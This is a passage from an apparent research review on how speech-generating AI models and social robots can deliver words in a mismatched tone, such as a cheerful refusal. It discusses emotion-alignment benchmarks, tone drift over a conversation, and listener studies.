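A native audio model usually starts speaking before it has finished planning. In MiniMind-O, the first complete set of speech tokens is ready after about ten steps, when the model has written only about ten text tokens, often less than a sentence. Gong notes that playback can begin before the text is complete.

The gap can be much longer in an audio reasoning model that fills the wait with a phrase such as "let me check that". Suppose the bedside dispenser says this brightly, then works out that the user has reached her limit for the night. The phrase has no voice-word conflict, because the words contain no bad news. But the bright tone suggests that the tablet is coming, and a few seconds later the dispenser refuses to give it.

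The opening could also affect the tone of the refusal. A talker that continues from its earlier speech tokens may carry some of the opening's cheerfulness into the bad news. If it switches to a grave tone at once, the refusal will suit the situation, but the user will hear the voice change abruptly within one reply.

This argument is an inference from how the systems work, not an experimental result. Gong tested whether the talker spoke the thinker's words correctly, not whether its tone changed when the plan changed. The problem may also be smaller when the model has all the facts before it speaks, because its early hidden states could already reflect the coming refusal. They can't when the answer depends on a record the system hasn't looked up yet.

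### EmoAlign

*EchoMind* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced EmoAlign, the most direct published measure of agreement between voice and words, as part of a larger test of empathy in speech models. The test has 1,137 scripts in which the words reveal nothing about the user's state. Recordings of each script vary the delivery or the background sound, so the same sentence might come from someone who is sobbing, whispering or laughing. The model then replies aloud.

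GPT-4o assigns a reference emotion to each reply, based on the content of the dialogue and the vocal cues. A speech emotion classifier called emotion2vec labels the emotion in the voice. EmoAlign is the percentage of replies in which the two labels match:

EmoAlign = replies whose detected emotion matches the reference emotion ÷ all replies × 100

Wang and colleagues describe the measure slightly differently, as the consistency between the emotion of a reply's text and that of its speech. If replies are instead scored against what the situation called for, a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the words and voice disagree, because they may both be unsuitable.

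The table shows the results on EchoMind. The two text-to-speech programs read out prepared replies, with a style prompt that specified the right emotion, while the other systems composed their own. The audio judge's rating is for emotion only.

| System | EmoAlign | Audio judge's rating for emotion (1–5) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini-TTS, with the right style prompt | 45.04% | 4.27 | 7.63% |
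| Doubao, a commercial voice system | 42.95% | 4.22 | 1.12% |
| CosyVoice2, with the right style prompt | 39.07% | 4.15 | 3.80% |
| SASLM | 35.61% | 4.24 | 4.56% |
| EMOVA-7B | 30.58% | 4.10 | 10.09% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 25.03% | 4.08 | 2.76% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 23.84% | 3.95 | 8.88% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 23.10% | 3.62 | 3.75% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 22.92% | 4.00 | 4.87% |
| Kimi-Audio | 22.64% | 3.77 | 6.99% |
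| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 21.44% | 3.71 | 4.14% |
| UltraVoice-7B | 17.34% | 4.01 | 4.21% |

Size alone seems to help little. Qwen3-Omni-30B is newer and has ten times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, yet its EmoAlign score is less than four percentage points higher. EMOVA-7B, which chooses an emotion label for its reply before producing the speech, scores higher than both. SASLM scores higher still with only three billion parameters, although its developers ran the comparison.

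Three human annotators' preferences put the three systems they compared in the same order as EmoAlign. They preferred SASLM to Qwen3-Omni-30B by a net margin of 14.2 percentage points, and GPT-4o-mini-TTS to SASLM by 16.7 points. These margins combine emotion, prosody and sound quality, so they are only weak support for EmoAlign.

### Why 25% does not mean that 75% of replies conflict

Qwen3-Omni-30B's score probably doesn't mean that three-quarters of its replies had a conflicting tone. In the same table, the audio judge gave those replies an average of 4.08 for emotion, on a scale where 4 means well aligned with only minor problems. Audio judges make errors too, but that average is hard to reconcile with a conflict in most replies.

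One reason for the low percentages is that the classifier makes mistakes. *Style Amnesia* (Lin, Chiang and Lee, 2025) compared a large version of emotion2vec with human listeners who judged whether synthetic speech had the requested emotion. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.476, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People also judge emotion in speech inconsistently. In CREMA-D, a widely used collection of emotional recordings, annotators who heard the same clip twice gave it the same label about 70% of the time.

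The labels are also coarse. Wang and colleagues' test covers seven emotions, but an assistant often needs to sound concerned, apologetic or reassuring. If GPT-4o picks "sad" as the right emotion for an apology and the classifier labels a gentle voice "neutral", the reply counts as a failure even though a listener might find it suitable.

Even with the correct emotion in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini-TTS matched the reference in only 45.04% of cases. Some of these mismatches must be real failures to convey the emotion, because text-to-speech programs don't always follow a style prompt, but 45% is still a more realistic benchmark for the other systems than 100%.

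A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let *c* be the share of replies whose voice really has the reference emotion, *a* the chance that the classifier confirms it when it does, and *f* the chance of an accidental match when it doesn't. Then:

EmoAlign = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *f*

If GPT-4o-mini-TTS always produced the right emotion, *a* would be 0.45. With *f* at 0.1, Qwen3-Omni-30B's score of 25% would then mean that 43% of its replies had the right emotion. With *f* at zero, the figure would be 56%. Both are well above 25%, but neither is a reliable estimate. If GPT-4o-mini-TTS sometimes missed the emotion, *a* would be higher and Qwen3-Omni-30B's true share lower. If the classifier has more trouble with subtle voices than with expressive ones, the share could be higher.

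EmoAlign also doesn't distinguish a missing emotion from a contradictory one. It falls by the same amount whether a sad message is spoken in a neutral voice or a delighted one, but only the delighted voice clearly conflicts with the words. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues report how often a reply's voice expressed the opposite emotion to its words, the figure that would matter most for the cheerful refusal.

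The scores also depend heavily on how the researchers ran the test. GLM-4-Voice scored 42.22% in Zhou and colleagues' paper but 23.84% in Wang and colleagues', and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 39.22% and 23.10%. Kimi-Audio scored almost the same in both, at 23.60% and 22.64%. The two papers describe the reference emotion differently, and Zhou and colleagues report each model's score under its best prompt, which may explain some of the difference. Scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

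A high EmoAlign score doesn't guarantee that people will rate the voice highly, either. GPT-4o-Audio had the highest score in Zhou and colleagues' test, 51.31%, but came last when three people rated how well three systems' voices responded to the user's vocal style and emotional state. It received 2.49 out of 5, while Qwen2.5-Omni-7B received 3.73 and Step-Audio 4.15, although their EmoAlign scores were only about 40%. The raters found GPT-4o-Audio's voice more formal and less warm than the others, which an emotion label doesn't capture.

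Some mismatches begin with how the model perceives the user's voice. When Zhou and colleagues gave each model the user's vocal cue along with the audio, an audio judge's rating of vocal empathy rose from 3.34 to 4.42 for GPT-4o-Audio, from 3.20 to 4.04 for Step-Audio and from 3.24 to 3.75 for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. These models could produce a more suitable voice than they normally did. Replies score higher when their voice mirrors the user's, which is not always the right response, but the size of the gains suggests that better perception would improve the tone of replies without any change to the talker.

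### Losing the tone during a conversation

EmoAlign scores individual replies, but a system may start in the right tone and lose it later. Lin and colleagues call this style amnesia. They told five native audio models to keep one speaking style for a whole conversation, then had a simulated user talk with them for four turns. The ten styles covered emotion, accent, volume and speed, and each model had 100 conversations per style. For comparison, they also tested a cascade that received the style instruction again at every turn.

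The table shows how often emotion2vec detected sadness when the instruction was to speak sadly. The last column shows how often each model sounded happy when the instruction specified only speed or volume, leaving the emotion up to the model.

| System | Sad, turn 1 | Sad, turn 2 | Sad, turn 3 | Sad, turn 4 | Happy by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 65% | 44% | 45% | 52.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85% | 32% | 18% | 9% | 68.8% |
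| Gemini Live | 72% | 54% | 47% | 51% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 17% | 4% | 4% | 0% | 76.8% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 17% | 4% | 4% | 1% | 93.7% |
| Cascade, reminded each turn | 62% | 58% | 60% | 64% | not reported |

The models kept a happy tone much more reliably. When told to sound happy, GPT-4o mini did so in 89% of its first replies and 84% of its fourth, while Gemini Live went from 91% to 92%. Happy and neutral voices made up more than 90% of every model's default speech, so a model that loses a sad tone probably returns to one of these. This would be a problem for a system that has to deliver bad news late in a conversation.

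Lin and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini could still correctly restate the instruction to speak sadly in every reply, even after it had largely stopped doing so. Restating the instruction before each reply reduced the average drop in its rate of sad replies after the first turn from 65.3 to 30.3 percentage points.

To look for a cause, Lin and colleagues measured how much Step-Audio 2 mini attended to an instruction about speaking speed. The instruction's share of the model's attention dropped from about 8% in the first reply to less than 0.6% in the fourth. This drop is consistent with the loss of style but doesn't prove that it caused the loss, because any single instruction will tend to receive a smaller share of attention as the conversation adds more text and sound.

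Three models followed most styles better when the instruction was in the user's first message than when it was in the system prompt, where developers commonly set a voice's tone. When told to speak sadly, GPT-4o sounded sad in 78% of first replies if the instruction was in the user's message and 39% if it was in the system prompt. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 85% and 33%. There were exceptions, especially for Step-Audio 2 mini, which kept up a fast pace in later turns slightly better when the instruction was in the system prompt.

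An instruction in the middle of a conversation can work well at first and then wear off. When the simulated user told GPT-4o to switch from an angry to a sad tone, 82% of the next replies sounded sad, but two turns later only 40% did. A reminder just before bad news may therefore work better than a general rule at the start, though Lin and colleagues did not test bad news.

Style amnesia can occur without a voice-word conflict. Lin and colleagues also classified the emotion of the text, and found that angry or sad wording often faded along with the angry or sad voice. When a model returns to cheerful words in a cheerful voice, the two match, though the model may now have a voice-situation conflict.

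All five models now have successors, which may maintain a style better. But the problem appeared in models with quite different designs, including a thinker-talker model and one that interleaves text and speech, so it is unlikely to be specific to one architecture.

### When the words are right and the tone is wrong

Text-to-speech programs can miss the tone even when given explicit instructions. The cascade in Lin and colleagues' study used Gemini-TTS, which got a style instruction for every reply. In the first turn, emotion2vec detected the requested emotion in 85% of happy replies, 73% of neutral ones and 62% of sad ones, but only 17% of angry ones. Classifier errors probably account for some of the failures but are unlikely to account for all of them, since the same classifier detected anger in 39% of GPT-4o mini's first replies.

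Zhou and colleagues had the same difficulty generating the user recordings for EchoMind. They made the clips with vocal cues such as sobbing or whispering one at a time and checked each immediately, and some took dozens of attempts. A live voice agent can't retry a sentence that many times while the user waits.

Ordinary tests of synthetic speech don't catch these failures, because they check only the words. A typical test transcribes the audio and compares the transcript with the intended text:

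word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the intended text

Gong measured the character error rate between the talker's speech and the thinker's text. MiniMind-O's rate was 0.0897, or about nine errors per 100 characters, and it rose to 0.2767 with a much narrower talker. This is useful for checking whether the talker says the planned words, but it doesn't measure tone, so a refusal spoken with delight and the same refusal spoken with regret would both score zero if every word was clear.

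In Wang and colleagues' table, word accuracy and suitability of tone vary almost independently. Qwen3-Omni-30B has the second-lowest word error rate but one of the lower EmoAlign scores. GPT-4o-mini-TTS has the highest EmoAlign score and one of the higher word error rates. Doubao does well on both measures.

Relying on word error rate alone could even make the tone worse. Speech recognition may mistranscribe a voice that trembles, laughs or drops to a whisper. A developer who discards every recording that is hard to transcribe, as Zhao and colleagues did with their training data, might lose some of the most expressive speech. Zhao and colleagues do not report whether this happened.

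### Refusals and bad news

None of these studies measured the tone of refusals or bad news, so it is still unknown how often a native audio model delivers a refusal in a cheerful voice. Zhou and colleagues' scripts cover 17 topics, including health and finance, but their results do not separate refusals from replies that grant a request. Wang and colleagues used the same dialogues. Lin and colleagues' conversations began with everyday questions, such as how to fight off sleepiness.

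If the models refused requests in the same tone they use for ordinary conversation, GPT-4o would sound happy in about half of its refusals and Step-Audio 2 mini in more than nine out of ten. But words such as "sorry" and "can't" could shift the voice away from that default. This effect might differ greatly between models, since GPT-4o mini usually sounded sad on its first attempt when told to, while Step-Audio 2 mini seldom did.

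## What listeners make of a voice that contradicts its words

How much a cheerful refusal matters depends on how the listener interprets it. Over a phone line or a smart speaker, the listener has only the words and the tone to go on, with no face or gesture to settle a contradiction between them. Psychologists have measured how people combine the two, mostly with recordings of human speakers. A smaller group of experiments has used synthetic voices.

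### The Test for Rating of Emotions in Speech

In the Test for Rating of Emotions in Speech (T-RES), people hear sentences whose words express one emotion and whose tone of voice expresses the same emotion, a different one or none. A woman might say "I got first place" angrily, or report cheerfully that her best friend is leaving the country. Listeners rate how far they agree that the speaker is angry, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), and do the same for fear, sadness and happiness. They judge the sentence as a whole in one task, only the words in another and only the tone in a third.

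In *Age-Related Differences in the Perception of Emotion in Spoken Language*, Ben-David, Gal-Rosenblum and colleagues compared 40 Hebrew speakers averaging 25 years old with 40 averaging 70. Each person listened in a quiet booth, at a volume adjusted to their hearing, and gave 288 ratings. They rated the sentences as a whole first, so that instructions to attend only to the words or only to the tone couldn't affect how they naturally combined the two.

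| What listeners rated | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| One channel that expressed the emotion, with the other neutral | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| One channel that did not express it, with the other neutral | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Increase when the channel they had to ignore expressed the emotion | 0.255 | 0.43 |
| Whole sentence, emotion only in the tone | 4.25 | 3.39 |
| Whole sentence, emotion only in the words | 2.87 | 3.61 |

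Both groups easily recognised emotion from the words when the tone was neutral, and from the tone when the words were neutral. Overall, they did about as well with either. This makes the results for conflicting sentences easier to interpret, because the actress's voice was not simply a clearer signal than her sentences.

Neither group could fully ignore one channel while rating the other. When listeners rated only the anger in a voice that was not angry, their average rating was 2.6 if the words were angry and 2.0 if they weren't. The effect is small, but these listeners were trying to ignore the words, which someone using a voice assistant has no reason to do.

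When the younger adults judged whole sentences, they gave much more weight to an emotion in the tone than to the same emotion in the words. The older adults gave slightly more weight to the words. Ben-David and colleagues also print a second set of averages for this comparison, with 4.0 for tone and 3.1 for words in the younger group, and 3.2 for tone and 3.7 for words in the older group. The size of each gap is uncertain, but both sets agree on its direction. Partial eta squared, the share of variation an effect explains once the other effects are set aside, was 0.34 for the younger adults' preference for tone and 0.11 for the older adults' preference for words.

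Both groups gave their highest ratings when words and tone expressed the same emotion, a very large effect (0.85). A cheerful refusal should therefore sound less happy than cheerful good news, even to a listener who relies mostly on tone.

The preference for tone in young listeners is well supported. It also appeared among 80 young adults who took an earlier English version of the test. Taitelbaum-Swead et al. (2022) report that, across several T-RES studies, more than 180 young people with normal hearing could not fully ignore either channel and gave more weight to prosody. The evidence for older adults comes from fewer people, though Ben-David and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which older listeners also relied less on tone.

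### Listeners follow the tone where models follow the words

Unlike young listeners, the audio models described earlier mostly follow the words. A reply can therefore pass a transcript check, or a check by a text-dominant model, and still sound pleased or bored to a listener.

The risk may be greatest with plain wording. "I can't give you another one until six" contains no emotional words, so listeners have little except the tone to judge the speaker's attitude by. Sympathetic wording would probably help a little. In the T-RES, sad words made a speaker seem sadder even when the voice was not sad, so "I'm so sorry" should convey some regret in a flat voice. But a young listener would probably still judge the speaker's attitude mainly by the flat tone.

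These ratings concern what the speaker seems to feel, not what the message says. A user who hears "not until six" in a delighted voice probably still understands that she has to wait, but she may misjudge or resent the attitude behind the refusal.

The emotion a listener hears can also depend on age. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a grandfather whose granddaughter tells him in an angry voice that she feels wonderful. Someone her own age would hear mostly anger, while he may hear both anger and happiness. An older patient might hear the dispenser's refusal as a mixture of good and bad news, so a developer who tests a medical device on students could misjudge how it sounds to the people who will use it. The older adults in the study had good hearing for their age and listened in ideal conditions, so noise would add to the uncertainty.

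Users may not recognise the problem as a mismatch between words and voice. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people find it difficult to judge whether the emotions in the two conflict. A user who hears a cheerful refusal might complain only that the assistant was rude.

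The T-RES also uses stronger emotional tones than most assistants do. Carl, Icht and Ben-David report in *A Cross-Linguistic Validation of the Test for Rating Emotions in Speech* that professional actresses made 750 recordings in each language for the English, German and Hebrew versions, from which researchers kept 32 with especially clear prosody. Listeners rated the intended emotions at about 5.5 out of 6 or higher. The researchers also gave all the recordings the same loudness, which removed a cue that normally helps distinguish anger and happiness from sadness. An assistant that sounds slightly too bright gives a weaker emotional cue than an actress performing joy, so listeners might give more weight to its words.

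### Experiments with synthetic voices

In an early experiment, people listened to news stories, film descriptions and health stories read by recorded or synthesised voices that sounded happy or sad. With both recorded and synthesised voices, the content seemed happier when the tone was happy than when it was sad. People liked the content more when the tone matched it, but found it more credible when the tone didn't match.

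The credibility result suggests that not every conflict reduces trust. Perhaps a mismatched voice sounds less as if it is trying to sell the story, though that is a guess. For refusals, the effect on how happy the content seemed is more worrying, because a cheerful voice might make a serious limit on medication seem minor.

*Developing Voices for Smart Homes*, a master's thesis by Boye (2007), tested a situation closer to the cheerful refusal. Forty native English speakers with a median age of 59 listened online to a synthetic voice reporting the success or failure of a household task. Each message, such as "The oven could not be switched off", had a happy version, with the pitch raised by 18%, and a sad version, with the pitch lowered by 16%. Participants rated how well the voice suited the message on a four-point scale. The happy voice with good news scored highest, at 3.07, but there was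 no interaction between voice and content, so success or failure made no reliable difference to which voice people found more suitable.

This counts against the idea that everyone strongly dislikes bad news in a cheerful voice, and it fits the T-RES finding that older adults rely less on tone. But Boye designed the experiment to detect differences larger than one standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The thesis also has no record of whether people used headphones or sat in a noisy room. An oven that won't switch off is also a different kind of bad news from a device that refuses a request for pain relief.

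More recently, Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied persuasion in *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*. They asked 335 people to imagine shopping with a voice assistant that read product reviews aloud. Positive and neutral voices persuaded them more than negative ones did. However, the experiment never paired a positive voice with a negative review, or a negative voice with a positive one, so it can't show how people respond when voice and words conflict.

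Pias and colleagues also cite two experiments on trust. Torre and colleagues found that people playing an investment game trusted a voice agent more when they could hear a smile in its voice. Kim and colleagues found that an urgent tone increased trust in emergencies. The tone that increases trust therefore seems to depend on the situation, which is a reason not to give an assistant one style for every reply. The first result suggests that an assistant that sounds cheerful could gain more trust than its answers deserve.

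Even a well-chosen tone helps only if listeners hear it as intended. In *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, Fan and Liu asked 38 Mandarin speakers to name the emotion in sentences with neutral words. The listeners were right for 79.82% of the human recordings and 72.65% of the clips from Seed-TTS, a modern speech synthesiser. The difference is small overall, with a Cohen's *d* (the gap measured in standard deviations) of 0.169. The significance test treats about 1,900 answers from 38 people as independent, which overstates the certainty of the difference.

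The gap was wider for sadness, which is probably the closest of the five tested emotions to the regret that suits a refusal. Listeners recognised it in 81.87% of the human recordings but only 69.85% of the synthetic ones.

In a second experiment, with 53 people, Fan and Liu told one group that all the voices were human and the other that all were AI, though both groups heard a mixture. On a seven-point scale, the group that believed the voices were human reported 1.16 points more trust and 1.25 points more empathy. The label affected trust in angry voices most (*d* = 1.365), followed by sad voices (0.733) and happy ones (0.572). This suggests that an assistant that sounds sorry may seem less sincere than a nurse who uses the same tone, although trust and empathy are not the same as perceived sincerity.

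These experiments recorded people's impressions and choices but did not test whether they understood or remembered the message. Jing and Laban cite research in which people needed measurably more effort to process mismatched words and voices, so comprehension could suffer too. How much this matters for a short spoken refusal is unknown.

### When calm sounds like composure and when it sounds like indifference

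A neutral voice looks like a safe choice if a cheerful one is risky and a sad one is hard to synthesise. *Advancing User-Voice Interaction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and a partial replication, *Neutral by Default?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), seem to support that choice. In these experiments, participants took the assistant's place and listened to a voice describing an emotional situation, such as a betrayal by a close friend or the discovery of a body in the woods at night. They then had 20 seconds to reply aloud in any way they liked.

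In the first experiment, 60 people gave 242 usable replies to five scenarios, three of them negative. In the second, 50 people gave 150 replies to three negative scenarios. Emotion recognition software most often labelled replies to angry, sad and frightened voices as neutral. In the second experiment, it labelled most of the men's replies neutral, while the women's were more often labelled sad or happy. The women also spoke faster in reply to a frightened voice than to a sad one.

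These results show how people answer someone who is upset. Nobody in distress heard and rated the replies, so the results don't show how upset people want to be answered. Ma and colleagues therefore go further than their data when they recommend a neutral first reply as a safe default.

The labels are also a problem, because the software sorted the replies into neutral, happy, sad, angry and fearful, with no category for concern or reassurance. It could have labelled both a steady, attentive voice and a bored one as neutral. A designer would most need to tell these two voices apart, because one sounds composed and the other indifferent.

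GPT-4o-Audio's formal voice received low ratings in Zhou and colleagues' test, which suggests that restraint alone does not come across as care. Pace also seems to matter, since replies to frightened voices are faster and people trust an urgent tone during emergencies.

The words also affect how a listener hears a neutral tone. "I'm calling the night nurse now" in a level voice will probably sound composed, because the words show that the device is acting on the problem. "Is there anything else I can help you with?" in the same voice, right after a refusal, is likely to sound indifferent. The experiments with single sentences and single replies can't test this, because the effect depends on what the listener has already heard.

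The evidence is thinnest for refusals and crises. Boye's failed household tasks are the closest any of these experiments came to a refusal, and Ma and colleagues' participants were comforting a recording from their own computers. People who are in pain or panicking may take in fewer of the words and rely more on the tone, or they might fix on a single word such as "no" and hardly notice how it sounded. A direct test would play the same refusal in bright, flat and gentle voices to people who actually wanted what they had asked for, then check what they understood and how they felt about the speaker.

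## Voice against face, gesture and lights in robots and devices

A listener can also see a robot's face, arms and posture, or a device's screen and lights, and these can support or contradict the voice. A native audio model produces sound and text but doesn't control motors or lights by itself, so whether the voice and body agree depends on how the developer has connected them.

### From the reply to the face and body

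In a typical talking robot, a language model writes the reply, a voice model sets its tone, and separate software selects a facial expression, gesture, posture or light. A native audio model combines the first two steps. The software that controls the body still needs input from the audio model, such as a transcript of the reply or a command issued during speech.

The software that moves a robot's face and body uses units unrelated to sound. Mishra, Skantze and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of Emotions in Human and Robot Faces*, used Furhat, a robot head with an animated face projected onto a mask. Its software represents each facial movement as a number between 0 (no movement) and 1 (the maximum), so happy and sad faces are different combinations of numbers. According to Janowski and André (2023), in *Nichtverbales Verhalten sozialer Roboter*, designers usually store a gesture, such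 as a wave or an emphatic beat of the hand, as a series of key positions that the motors reach in turn. These numbers and positions don't change when the voice becomes gentler or more urgent unless a developer programs the connection.

One way to connect the voice, face and lights is to have them all use a shared emotional state, such as "concerned, low intensity". Without it, each part determines the emotion separately and the results can conflict, as they did when the bedside dispenser got a gentler voice but kept its green light.

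Conflicts can also arise when one part of the system uses only text. Better perception in the voice model can then expose a weakness in the face software. If a user says "I'm fine" while crying, for example, a voice model that responds to the crying answers softly, but face software that receives only the transcript selects a smile. A voice model that also followed the words would answer cheerfully and match the smile, but both would be wrong for the user.

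A robot's hardware can also make its face or body conflict with its words. Pepper, a humanoid robot with movable arms, head and torso, has a fixed face that looks slightly happy. Janowski and André also describe a safety function in Pepper and the smaller robot NAO that makes the robot sit down or let its arms hang when its motors overheat. Designers use hanging arms to help show sadness, so an overheated robot could look sad while giving good news.

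### A smile that lasts too long

Voice and face can conflict even when the software picks the right emotion for both, because they don't start and stop together. If a small care robot replaced the bedside dispenser, a user might ask it for another tablet, and the robot might fill the wait with a friendly phrase before refusing. The delays in this timeline are illustrative.

| Time since the user stopped speaking | Voice | Face |
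|---|---|---|
| 0.8 seconds | Starts "Let me check that for you" in a friendly tone | Starts a smile, which the software holds for 3 seconds |
| 2.2 seconds | Starts "I'm sorry, I can't give you another one until six" in a sober tone | Still smiling |
| 2.9 seconds | About to say "can't" | Still smiling, although the software has now selected a concerned expression |
| 3.8 seconds | Midway through the refusal | Smile ends and the face starts to change |
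| 4.2 seconds | Near the end of the refusal | Concerned expression complete |

The smile suited the friendly phrase and the concerned expression suited the refusal, so a log of the selected emotions would look correct. But the user saw a smile for the first 1.6 seconds of the bad news, including the word "can't", and the concerned expression was not complete until 2 seconds in.

The length of the conflict depends on how long the software takes to select a new expression (*L*), how much longer it holds the old one (*H*) and how long the face takes to move (*M*). If a new expression has to wait for the old one to finish, then:

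length of conflict = the larger of *L* and *H*, plus *M*

In the example, *L* is 0.7 seconds, *H* is 1.6 and *M* is 0.4, so the conflict lasts 2 seconds. If the new expression could interrupt the smile, the conflict would last *L* + *M*, or 1.1 seconds. The robot could avoid the conflict by delaying the refusal until the face was ready, but the user would wait another 1.1 seconds for an answer.

An animated face can change almost at once, but a robot's arms take longer. Janowski and André explain that robots usually speed up and slow down their motors over several hundred milliseconds to reduce wear. A gesture also has a preparation phase before the part that carries its meaning and a return phase after it, so arms raised in welcome may still be coming down when a spoken refusal begins. A tick on a screen can contradict the voice for even longer, because it stays until something replaces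 it.

A robot can look away instead of smiling while it waits for an answer. Janowski and André describe a study in which the NAO robot looked away at the start of its sentence, which gave people the impression that it was considering its reply carefully. Looking away suits both a yes and a no, so it is safer than a smile when the system hasn't yet determined its answer.

### Pepper's reactions to films

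No published experiment seems to have measured conflict between voice and body in a robot, smart speaker, toy or car that runs a native audio model. The evidence comes from older robots and virtual characters, most of which gave scripted replies. It can show how people react to a conflict but not how often current systems produce one.

The most relevant experiment used the robot Pepper. Thirty people, with an average age of 29.5, each watched a happy, a sad and a surprising short film clip with the robot in a laboratory furnished as a living room. After each clip, Pepper turned to the participant and reacted for 20 to 50 seconds. An experimenter in the next room triggered the reactions, but participants believed the study was testing whether the robot could detect emotions in films.

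Pepper's words only described the scene, such as an injured boxer asking to see his son. Pepper expressed the emotion through the pitch, timing and loudness of a synthetic voice, added sounds such as a gasp, and its body. It showed happiness by holding its trunk straight, raising and spreading its arms, and moving quickly. It showed sadness by bowing its head and trunk and moving slowly.

In some reactions, both the voice and the body suited the clip. In others, they agreed with each other but not with the clip, as when Pepper reacted happily to the sad clip. In the rest, the voice and body conflicted, and only one suited the clip. Participants then named the robot's main emotion from a list and rated its believability, intelligence and likability.

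The researchers discarded 12 of the 90 ratings because the clip had not produced the intended emotion in the participant. That left only seven to ten ratings for each combination of clip and reaction.

| Clip | Voice and body suited the clip | Voice and body agreed but did not suit the clip | Voice and body conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | Happy reaction: 8 of 8 chose happiness | Sad reaction: 8 of 9 chose sadness | Happy and sad: 4 of 8 chose happiness, 3 sadness |
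| Sad | Sad reaction: 9 of 10 chose sadness | Happy reaction: 6 of 9 chose happiness, 3 amusement | Happy and sad: 4 of 9 chose happiness, 2 sadness |
| Surprising | Surprised reaction: 6 of 8 chose surprise | Sad reaction: 4 of 7 chose sadness, 3 surprise | Surprised and sad: 7 of 9 chose surprise, none sadness |

When the robot looked happy and sounded sad, or the reverse, some people saw happiness and others sadness. Two of the nine who watched the sad clip chose "neutral", perhaps as a compromise. When surprise was combined with sadness, however, the researchers think the large, fast movements and the gasp overwhelmed the subtler signs of sadness.

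Across the three clips, 23 of 26 people (88%) named the emotion that suited the clip when the voice and body both expressed it, but only 13 of 26 (50%) did when they conflicted. The odds of a correct answer, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one, fell by 87%, from about 7.7 to 1. The researchers found the same drop in a regression that also accounted for the emotion shown and the participant's gender and empathy. With so few people, the true drop in the odds could plausibly be from 38% to 97%.

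The researchers also give an average recognition rate of 77% for the conflicting reactions, which seems to contradict this. But that average counts either of the two emotions as correct.

Participants could usually still recognise the robot's emotion when its voice and body agreed but didn't suit the clip, and recognition did not drop significantly in the regression. The recognition rate for the sad reaction to the surprising clip is uncertain because the paper reports it as 57% in one place and 29% in another. A test of emotion recognition won't detect the conflict between voice and situation when a robot is clearly happy at the wrong moment, so the ratings of the robot matter more here.

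The researchers ranked all the ratings from lowest to highest and averaged the ranks for each type of reaction. A higher rank is better, and the middle rank is about 39.

| Rating | Voice and body suited the clip | Voice and body conflicted | Voice and body agreed but did not suit the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believability | 54.33 | 33.04 | 27.50 |
| Perceived intelligence | 54.23 | 35.75 | 26.54 |
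| Likability | 48.69 | 31.30 | 36.71 |

Pepper scored significantly worse on every scale when its reaction contained either kind of conflict, and the two kinds did not differ significantly. The researchers conclude that one unsuitable channel does almost as much harm as a wholly unsuitable reaction, but an experiment this small could easily have missed a difference.

The statistical tests also treat the ratings as if they came from different people, although most participants gave more than one. One test even reports a significant difference between recognition rates of 90% and 89%. The ratings are more convincing than the recognition tests, because the gaps are large and go in the same direction on all three scales. But they come from mostly Austrian participants who watched films with a robot and didn't need anything from it.

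### Which signal people follow

When people judge emotion from a face or a voice, they find it hard to ignore the other. In one experiment, participants judged whether a face looked happy or sad while a voice spoke a neutral sentence in a happy or sad tone. The tone influenced their judgments even though they were told to ignore it, and the face influenced their judgments of the voice in the same way. Later work found that posture also affects which emotion people hear in a voice.

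More expressive signals seem to have more influence. When researchers combined recorded human voices with the simpler face of a virtual character, the voice dominated people's judgments, though the face still had some effect. The results for the surprised and sad Pepper robot fit this pattern. Pepper's older synthetic voice was probably less expressive than a good native audio model's, so the same robot with a newer voice might be judged more by voice and less by body than the 2019 results suggest.

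*Smiling in the Face and Voice of Avatars and Robots* (Torre, Holk and colleagues, 2024) suggests that face and voice also contribute different information. In two online studies, people watched virtual characters and social robots whose face and voice expressed matching or conflicting emotions, and rated how pleasant and how activated each one seemed. The face mainly conveyed pleasantness (valence), and the voice mainly conveyed activation (arousal). If the same holds for the care robot, a smile during an urgent warning could dangerously mislead people into thinking the situation is exciting and pleasant.

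A virtual character with a moving face could convey both valence and arousal through its appearance alone, so its voice did not need to match. But robots with fixed faces needed both visual and vocal signals to convey the intended emotion. This suggests that a conflict between voice and body would be more harmful in a robot like Pepper than in a character on a screen.

A conflict may also affect what people do. In *The Effect of Audio-Visual Smiles on Social Influence*, Torre, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) created a virtual character that smiled with its face, its voice or both. First, 98 people rated the character online. Museum visitors then played a cooperative survival game with it in three experiments, with 597, 78 and 101 participants. People reacted differently when the character smiled with both face and voice than when it smiled with only one, but the researchers describe these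 results as exploratory.

Conflicting signals do not always make a character less appealing. In an earlier experiment with a virtual agent, people rated mismatched faces and voices as warmer and more engaging when the face or voice was happy or warm than when it was neutral or concerned. One warm signal may therefore improve the overall impression, but this does not help a robot that needs to convey that something is wrong.

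### Apologies with the wrong gesture

Jost, Le Pévédic and Duhaut (2012), in *Study of the Importance of Adequacy to Robot Verbal and Non Verbal*, tested what happens when a robot's body contradicts an apology. The Pepper experiment couldn't test this because Pepper's words were neutral. The 2012 study used a small humanoid robot, and its participants were 60 visitors and competitors at a robotics competition, with an average age of 18. They imagined that the robot had recommended a film. In one scenario they disliked the film and the robot apologised. In the other they liked it and the robot congratulated itself on its good advice.

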